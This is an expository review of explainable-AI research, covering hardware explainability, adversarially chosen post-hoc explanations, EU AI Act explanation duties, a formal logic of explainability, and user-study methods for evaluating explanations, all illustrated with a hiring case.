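The microchip paper by Speith and colleagues looks for gaps across many stakeholders at once. It extends the chain to hardware because software runs on chips, and someone can tamper with a chip so that it manipulates the software. A person who understood only the program could be wrongly confident in the whole system. The framework has its own five classes of stakeholder: designers, manufacturers, system integrators, policymakers and watchdogs, and end users.

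The 18 experts in the survey used five-point scales to rate how important each of eight goals is to each stakeholder, how applicable each explainability approach is to each stakeholder, and how useful each approach is for each goal. A gap exists when a goal matters to stakeholders but they can't use any of the approaches that would serve it.

The experts thought safety and trust mattered to end users, but standards and certification, the approach they rated most applicable to this group, averaged only 2.6 out of 5. They considered open hardware and trusted manufacturing well suited to creating trust but of limited applicability to anyone except manufacturers, although both are part of the EU's strategy for its chip industry. They also thought manufacturers had little need for explainability, since a factory can check that its chips work correctly without understanding what they do.

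These averages come from a small group recruited through the researchers' professional networks and then through referrals, and Speith and colleagues treat the gaps only as starting points for further investigation. They also claim that a system is not truly explainable unless its hardware is explainable, which seems too strong. Under Chazette and colleagues' definition, explainability concerns a particular aspect of a system, and April can understand why the company rejected her without knowing anything about the system's chips.

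For end users, Speith and colleagues suggest labels like the nutrition labels on food. A label could work well if its author is honest. But one reason for studying chips is that a hostile manufacturer might build in a back door, and such a manufacturer would also be willing to print a reassuring label.

### When the explainer gains from misleading

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative contexts from adversarial ones. In a cooperative context, such as a developer debugging her own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial context, the parties' interests conflict. For example, a bank that has refused a loan benefits from an explanation that the customer can't contest. The paper argues that post hoc explanations of single decisions are unsuitable for adversarial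 contexts.

The company could make a complaint from April less likely without lying to her. It could truthfully tell her either "without the gap, we would have invited you," which might prompt a complaint, or "with 7.2 years of experience, we would have invited you," which probably wouldn't. If it gave her a bar chart instead, it could compare her with a reference applicant who also has a gap, and the gap would not appear in the chart.

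Bordt and colleagues list the choices that give an explainer this freedom: the explanation method, its settings, the exact model, and the data that some methods use for comparison. They tested how much these choices matter on standard datasets:

- In a credit dataset with 20 inputs, every person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
- They trained two models of similar accuracy on the same credit data. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other.
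- Four attribution methods gave markedly different accounts of the same prediction about one person's income.
- On tumour data, explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods differ partly because they measure different things. This doesn't help April much, because the company decides which of these things to measure.

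They conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. In April's case, it would be more accurate to say that there are several true answers to different questions. A regulator could partly remedy this by fixing the question in advance, for example by requiring companies to report every change that would have reversed a rejection on its own. The company could then no longer leave out the gap, but it would still choose the model, which determines which changes reverse a decision.

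People who deal with each other repeatedly can also have a reason to be honest, since someone whose explanations turn out to be false loses trust. That incentive may be weaker in April's case, because she gets one letter and may never apply again.

Bordt and colleagues argue that the auditor, Sam, can't tell for her whether the explanations match the system unless he can submit test applications, and that he would then no longer need the company's explanations. He could test the decisions directly, for example by comparing invitation rates for women and men. Access to the source code and training data would let him rule out crude manipulation, but he would still have no "correct" explanation to compare with the company's.

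This is a convincing argument against relying on the company's explanations, but a less convincing one against explanations in general. Sam can't test every combination of inputs, and an explanation he generates himself may suggest where to look, as LIME did with the snow behind the wolves. Bordt and colleagues accept that some of an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, and say what matters is that the examiner designs and runs them. April can't submit test applications, so she needs somebody like Sam to do it for her.

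Conflicts of interest also affect the feedback step. If the misleading letters reduce complaints, the company has met its goal and has no reason to fix anything, even though April has not met hers.

Bordt and colleagues treat the developer of a system and the business that uses it as a single party, because their interests typically align. But a vendor who wants to keep a contract may have reasons to hide a hiring system's weaknesses from the company that bought it.

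### Who must understand what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals separately with the vendor, as the *provider* of the system, and the company, as its *deployer*. The table lists four articles relevant to April's case. The first three entries follow Hummel and colleagues, and the last follows the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

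| Article | Who has the duty | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | Provider | Enable human oversight, so that the person operating the system understands what its input and output mean for the task |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to competent people with the training and authority they need, and tell people when a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them |
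| 86 | Deployer | Give affected people, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 14 comes closest to specifying a person and what that person has to understand. Article 13 names only the deployer, which is usually an organisation, and doesn't specify whether the recruiter, the manager or the legal department has to be able to interpret the output. None of the four sets a level of understanding or a way to test for it. Hummel and colleagues note that the Act states obligations without concrete technical requirements, which European standards bodies are to work out. Article 26 does cover whether the overseer has the training and authority to act, which many studies of explanations leave out.

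Article 86 gives April a right to information but doesn't specify what she should be able to do with it. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Suppose the company writes that its system ranked the applicants, a manager made the final decision, and the main elements were experience, test results and continuity of employment. April would know what mattered, but not whether the gap in her employment had acted as a stand-in for her sex. A court might have to decide whether such a letter was meaningful enough.

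Most of these duties don't yet apply to hiring systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 13, 14 and 26 for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for systems in areas such as employment and education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Under the amended *Article 113*, high-risk systems that fall under EU product safety law have until 2 August 2028.

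It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The European Commission's *Article 86* page shows that the article belongs to a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. April might therefore have to wait until December 2027 to rely on it.

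### Explainability as knowledge of causes

In *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) write explainability as a logical formula that a computer can check, unlike the word "meaningful", which lawyers can argue about for years. They describe a system by all its possible runs, where a run is a complete history of what everyone did and how the system responded. Each *agent*, or participant, observes only part of a run. An agent *knows* something if it is true in every run that would have looked the same to that agent so far.

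Their main requirement says that whenever an effect occurs, the agent knows which of its own actions caused it:

$$\square\,\bigl(\psi \rightarrow \exists X.\ \mathsf{K}_a(X \overset{Act(a)}{\leadsto} \psi)\bigr)$$

Here ψ is the effect, such as a rejection, and □ means "at every point in time". $\mathsf{K}_a$ means "agent *a* knows that", and the bracketed part after it means that *X* is the cause of ψ among *a*'s own actions. A cause is counterfactual, meaning that it captures the smallest changes to those actions that would have prevented the effect. Other versions of the formula require knowledge of causes among other people's actions, or among everyone's.

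Finkbeiner and colleagues illustrate the requirement with a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at each step and the first bidder wins. Suppose Bidder 1 bids at the third step and loses because Bidder 2 bid at the second. Bidder 1 would have won by bidding at the first step, and could have won a tie by bidding at the second. But if bidders see only their own bids and the auctioneer, Bidder 1 can't rule out that Bidder 2 bid at the first step, in which case bidding at the second would have been too late. Bidder 1 therefore doesn't know what caused the loss.

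| Version of the auction | Loser knows what they should have done | Bidder 2's bids stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Bidders see only their own bids | No | Yes |
| Bidders see all bids | Yes | No |
| Bidders see their own bids and a signal when the first bid arrives | Yes | Yes, with three or more bidders |

The signal reveals when someone bid but not who. With only two bidders, the one who hasn't bid can work out that the other has. Hiring can involve the same conflict. If the company tells April it rejected her for asking for too much pay, and she sees it accept someone with a very similar application, she can infer something about that person's salary.

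Unlike the legal wording, the formula requires its user to state who should know the cause of which effect, when they should know it, and whose actions count as possible causes. April would want to know about her own actions, while a bidder who suspected collusion would need to know about other people's. The prototype by Finkbeiner and colleagues can then check a model of the system, including its privacy, before anyone uses the system. If the check shows that even a perfect reasoner couldn't work out the cause from what April sees, rewording the explanation won't help, and the company has to give her more information.

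However, the method needs an accurate model of the system with a limited number of states. Finkbeiner and colleagues tested it on auctions and simple games with up to several thousand states, far fewer than a neural network has. In an adversarial context, someone would also have to check that the company hadn't supplied a model of a fairer system than the one it uses.

A passed check is much weaker evidence of human understanding. The agents in the formula remember everything they have seen, know every possible run of the system and draw every logical conclusion. They have no mistaken beliefs about career breaks, never run out of time and can't be fooled by a misleading bar chart, because they know how the system produces it. Finkbeiner and colleagues treat how to present explanations to people as outside the scope of their paper.

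April's case shows how much this omits. Suppose a neural network makes its decision using only her application, without any randomness, and she knows everything she entered. An ideal agent in her position could calculate the result of every possible change to the application, so the network would satisfy the formula before the company sent her any explanation.

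## How each link is measured and whether the whole chain has been tested

Speith and Langer sort evaluation methods by whether they measure explanatory information, understanding or desiderata. To assess the information, a developer can check that the company's letter to April describes the system accurately before it is sent. Afterwards, a researcher can test April's understanding by asking her to predict what the system would do with a changed application, or measure a desideratum by counting how many applicants get unfair rejections reversed. Speith and Langer also separate *objective* methods, which need no participants, from *human-centred* ones, which do. A quiz about the system therefore counts as human-centred, though many psychologists would call it objective.

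Crossing the two distinctions gives six cells, and Speith and Langer looked for examples of each in an earlier review by Vilone and Longo.

| Target | Objective | Human-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory information | Fidelity, completeness, stability under small changes to the input | Ratings of an explanation, comparisons between explanations |
| Understanding | Size of the model | Questionnaires, interviews, tasks such as predicting an output |
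| Desiderata | None found | Trust, confidence, usability, debugging, performance with the system |

They call these examples unrepresentative and leave open whether a larger search would fill the empty cell. It may stay nearly empty because an explanation can make a system fairer only if somebody uses it, and evaluating what they did with it involves people. Sam's count of invitation rates measures fairness without any participants, but it can't show that an explanation made the system fairer.

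### What a good result leaves open

A printout of every weight in a neural network would be perfectly faithful to the network, but a reader would learn nothing from it. Dembinsky and colleagues drew 41 groups of measures from 362 publications, and none of them involves testing explanations on people. An explanation might therefore do well on every measure and still not help its readers understand the system.

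Measures of understanding also have gaps. Researchers haven't agreed on how small a model has to be for people to understand it, and Speith and Langer cite evidence that people sometimes find a larger model easier to comprehend. Self-ratings can be wrong because people may think they understand a system when they don't. The satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues also mixes two links of the chain. People rate whether an explanation is detailed enough on some items and whether they now understand the system on others, so a high total could come mostly from either.

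Measuring directly whether people reach the goal avoids these problems, and Speith and Langer accept that this can be enough when the goal is well specified and people reach it. When people don't reach it, the measurement doesn't show which link failed.

London's advice to test algorithms as we test drugs also applies to explanation methods. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues that adding an explanation method to a system doesn't guarantee any of the hoped-for benefits until someone has tested for them.

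Researchers measure the links separately partly because different fields study different links. According to *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), machine-learning researchers have mostly studied technical limitations such as poor robustness and faithfulness, while researchers in other fields, including the social sciences, have studied whether explanations meet users' needs or fit their prior beliefs.

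### Testing the parts and then the whole

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, think the parts of an explanation system should be tested separately, provided they are also tested together. They divide the system into the algorithm that extracts information from a model, the text or chart that presents that information, and the way the system communicates with the person. They compare their proposal to software engineering, where programmers test single components, then groups of components, then the whole program, and finally whether the program meets its users' needs.

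For April's letters, the developer could test a single component by resubmitting her application without the gap and checking that the decision changes. The next steps would be to check that the program puts this result into the right letter, and then to run the whole process from application to printed page. The final test would need applicants to use their letters, for example to decide whether they had grounds for a complaint.

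Someone who ran only the final test and got a bad result wouldn't know which part to repair. A good result could be worse, because an explanation can be effective but incorrect. Sokol and Vogt point out that such an explanation is dangerous because people will act on it, while a correct but ineffective one only wastes effort.

Testing the parts also helps when a reader objects to an explanation. If the manager says that a letter makes no sense, the letter may describe the model inaccurately, the model may rely on a meaningless pattern, or the manager may be wrong about recruitment. Once the developer has shown that the letter matches the model, only the last two possibilities remain.

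Sokol and Vogt hope their approach will also save researchers work. They say a new algorithm for counterfactual explanations needs only technical tests, because earlier researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. This is hard to reconcile with their own observation that results from user studies tend not to carry over to new contexts. Even if borrowers in a study made good use of counterfactuals, the company would learn little from it about applicants who read that they need 7.2 years of experience.

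The explanations of inherently interpretable models are accurate by construction, so the only tests they still need are with people. Sokol and Vogt report research in which people found the formula of a linear model confusing and drawings of decision trees misled people into thinking the feature at the top was the most important.

They also doubt that language models can replace human participants, because each context in which people use explanations is too specific. If they are right, April may not see the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with language models as readers.

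### Tests of ability

XAI researchers had been testing people's abilities for years before anyone sorted those abilities into six clusters. When Ribeiro and colleagues evaluated LIME, they asked participants to choose between equally accurate classifiers that relied on different strategies, which tests assessing. Other participants had to find out why a classifier was failing, which tests explaining, or improve one after seeing explanations, which tests intervening. Piltaver and colleagues (2014) gave people decision trees and asked them to work out a tree's output for a given input, check parts of a tree, and identify which values would have to change for the tree to give a different answer.

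Tasks like these are much better evidence of understanding than a rating on a five-point scale. But participants in such studies only have to study the model, while the manager is trying to fill a vacancy and has more than the system to think about.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested how well people could predict a model's output and how they used its predictions. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Every participant saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers randomly varied only how the model was presented, with two inputs or eight and with its weights visible or hidden.

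In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people guessed what the model would predict for an apartment, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group estimated prices without the model. As the researchers expected, people who saw the two-input model with its weights were the best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow those predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, since it was more accurate than the participants.

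The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored how few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights, including the $350,000, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants, where the researchers divided the prices by ten to bring them closer to the national average.

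Seeing a model's weights didn't always help people predict its output either. In an unplanned analysis by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the group given the most information, all eight weights, was the worst of the four groups at guessing the model's predictions.

The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded people, who then failed to notice that the apartment was unusual. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw any model, and those who later saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared for participants who also saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual.

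The result about mistakes depends heavily on one strange apartment. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups in the first experiment didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's prediction. Even so, a company that tested its manager only on predicting the system's output could choose a presentation that made him worse at catching its errors.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with one

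Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, examined this risk by using similar explanations in two tasks. In both, participants saw 24 pictures of meals, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. In the *proxy task*, 183 people predicted what a simulated AI would answer. In the *actual task*, 102 other people answered the question themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw the recommendation alone and 18 had no AI.

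One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw each type for half of the pictures.

| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Actual: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
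| Actual: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Actual: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who relied on prediction accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either type of explanation. One who relied on trust would have chosen similar meals after the proxy task and ingredients after the actual task. But people caught more of the AI's errors when they were shown similar meals.

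One of the pictures suggests why. The AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four similar meals it showed were fries, so a participant could spot the mistake by comparing the photographs. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* found broadly similar results in an experiment on the riskier task of picking mushrooms. It compared similar examples with two other kinds of explanation, and the examples generally improved decisions most, although the effects varied from item to item. All three kinds seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt the AI.

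Buçinca and colleagues attribute the different results of their two tasks to mental effort. People have to read an AI's explanations to predict its decisions from them, but people judging a meal can skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers also asked 11 people to do the actual task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people in the proxy task had. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. The result could also be due to who took part, since the group was small and mostly graduate students.

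Buçinca and colleagues' evidence against proxy tasks is stronger for trust than for performance. People trusted and preferred one type of explanation in the proxy task and the other type in the actual task. Performance didn't reverse, because the two types did equally well in the proxy task and about equally well overall in the actual one, differing only when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast in performance was less pronounced.

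Buçinca and colleagues' evidence that explanations helped at all is weaker than it looks. People answered 46% of questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations, and 74% with recommendations and explanations. The reported means imply that the AI was right about 75% of the time, so people with explanations did roughly as well as if they had always followed it. The 6-point gain from explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the test appears to have treated 2,016 answers as independent when they came from only 84 people, 19 of whom saw no explanations. The comparison between the two types of explanation doesn't have this problem. The researchers also repeated both experiments and report the same main results.

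In the actual task, the only measure of understanding was people's own rating of it. Ratings averaged 3.84 out of 5 with explanations and 3.67 without, and didn't differ between explanations that used similar meals and those that used ingredients. So they can't account for the 15-point difference in catching errors. People may have learned something about the AI from the similar meals that their ratings didn't reflect, or they may have just looked more carefully at the food.

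### When people know little about the task

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) measured both understanding and decisions in the same people, using questions as well as ratings to test understanding. They asked 782 participants to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the reoffending task.

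For each of 32 cases, participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then made a final one. Some saw no explanations, while the others saw one of four types: the overall importance of each feature, each feature's contribution to the prediction, similar cases, or counterfactuals. Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it only as much as its reliability warranted.

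The effects differed greatly between the two tasks. On the tree task, many of the explanations produced none of the three benefits. This result agrees with Chen and colleagues' argument that people need intuitions about a task to judge a model's answers. It also goes further than their argument, because their first theorem allows people without such intuitions to learn about the model itself. However, the tasks also differed in their data and subject matter, so people's knowledge may not fully account for the difference in effects. The extended study, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested for the same three benefits in three randomised experiments.

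Researchers who looked only at decisions have often found little benefit from explanations. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021) found that an AI's predictions tended to make people more accurate, but it found no conclusive evidence that adding explanations had a meaningful effect. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right, and explanations didn't significantly change this. The AI's accuracy was the best predictor of how well people did.

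Positive results also need careful reading. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, observe that in earlier studies explanations improved decisions only where the AI alone outperformed both the person alone and the best human-AI team. People in those studies could have made better decisions just by agreeing with the AI more often.

The meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite also found no significant benefit. But it averages total effects on decisions, so it can't show which link is weak, or whether explanations helped people who knew the subject and misled those who didn't.

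### Separating understanding from other routes

Mediation analysis is the obvious way to test whether explanations work by improving understanding, an assumption that Speith and Langer say researchers rarely test. Suppose that explanations raise managers' accuracy at predicting the hiring system by 10 percentage points, and that each of those points raises the percentage of decisions they get right by 0.3 points. The indirect effect, through better prediction, is 10 × 0.3 = 3 points. If explanations improve decisions by 5 points in total, the direct effect is the remaining 2.

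If a researcher randomly chooses which managers see explanations, she can trust the 10 and the 5, apart from chance variation, because the two groups were alike beforehand. She can't trust the 0.3 in the same way, because it comes from comparing managers who predict the system well with managers who predict it badly, and randomising who sees explanations doesn't randomise who understands the system.

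The table shows how wrong the result can be. In it, half of the managers are careful and half are hasty, and understanding the system does not affect anyone's decisions.

| Managers | Correct predictions without explanations | Correct predictions with explanations | Correct decisions without explanations | Correct decisions with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 70% | 76% | 81% |
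| Hasty | 40% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 50% | 60% | 73% | 78% |

Explanations still improve predictions by 10 points and decisions by 5. Within each column of the experiment, careful managers are 20 points better than hasty ones at predicting the system and 6 points better at deciding, so each extra point in prediction goes with 0.3 points in decisions (6 ÷ 20). The researcher would therefore calculate an indirect effect of 3 points (10 × 0.3) and a direct effect of 2, as before. The true indirect effect is 0 and the true direct effect is 5, because the 0.3 reflects carefulness, not understanding. She could adjust for carefulness if she had measured it, but not for differences between managers that she didn't think of.

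A larger experiment of the same kind would only give her a more precise wrong answer. She needs to change managers' understanding by some means other than the explanation, and to choose by lot whose understanding she changes. For example, she could train half of the managers until they predict the system as well as people who have seen explanations, and give the others an equally long course on an unrelated part of the software. She would then show explanations to a random half of each group. If the training teaches everything about the system that the explanations could, she should see one of these patterns in the percentage of correct decisions:

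| Group | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated course | 73% | 78% |
| Training, if understanding accounts for 3 of the 5 points | 76% | 78% |
| Training, if understanding accounts for none of them | 73% | 78% |

The design has its own weaknesses. Training may also make managers more confident or more interested in the job, and the unrelated course would only partly control for this. The design also works best for general facts, such as the deduction for employment gaps, because no course can teach a manager in advance why a large neural network will reject April in particular.

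Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used similar reasoning in their fourth experiment. They suspected that visible weights harmed people's estimates by keeping them from noticing an unusual apartment, so they made some people notice it. The harm nearly disappeared, which is better evidence for this explanation than a correlation between noticing and accuracy would have been. But they were testing why transparency did harm. Like Buçinca and colleagues and Wang and Yin, they randomly assigned what people saw and did not directly control how well people understood the model.

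A researcher can also keep the form of an explanation while removing what people could learn from it. Lai and Tan's random highlights come close to this, and they helped people nearly as much as the real ones. But the random highlights may also have drawn attention to the wrong words, in which case even the small difference between the two would overstate what people learned from the real ones.

### Three further ways to get the wrong answer

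Multiplying correct estimates of the two links can still mislead if the links hold for different people. Suppose half of the managers are experienced recruiters who already know what the explanations contain. They learn nothing from the explanations, though each point of understanding gained from another source would improve their decisions by 0.6 points. The other half are new to recruitment. The explanations make them 20 points better at predicting the system, but they can't yet use this to judge applicants.

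On average, explanations add 10 points of understanding, and each point of understanding adds 0.3 points to decisions, so the product is again 3. But the indirect effect is 0 × 0.6 = 0 for the recruiters and 20 × 0 = 0 for the newcomers, so explanations improve nobody's decisions by increasing understanding. This pattern could easily occur in practice, because the people with the most to learn about a system may often be those who know least about the task. The researcher would have to estimate both links within each group before multiplying.

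The choice of test also affects the estimates. A "direct" effect includes everything that doesn't pass through the ability the researcher measured. If explanations help the manager recognise bad rankings but she tests only whether he can predict rankings, his improvement will look unrelated to understanding. A short or unreliable test causes a similar error. If half of the variation in managers' scores within each group is noise, her estimate of 0.3 will shrink to about 0.15, and the indirect effect will appear to be 1.5 points and the direct effect 3.5.

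Then she has to decide when to give the test. Wang and Yin asked their questions after participants had finished all 32 cases. By then, people may have learned about the model from the decisions themselves, so their answers don't show what they understood while they were deciding. Testing people first avoids this but may change how they decide, much as thinking aloud seems to have changed people's preferences in the study by Buçinca and colleagues. The researcher could check for this by giving the test beforehand to a random half of the managers and comparing their decisions with those of the other half.
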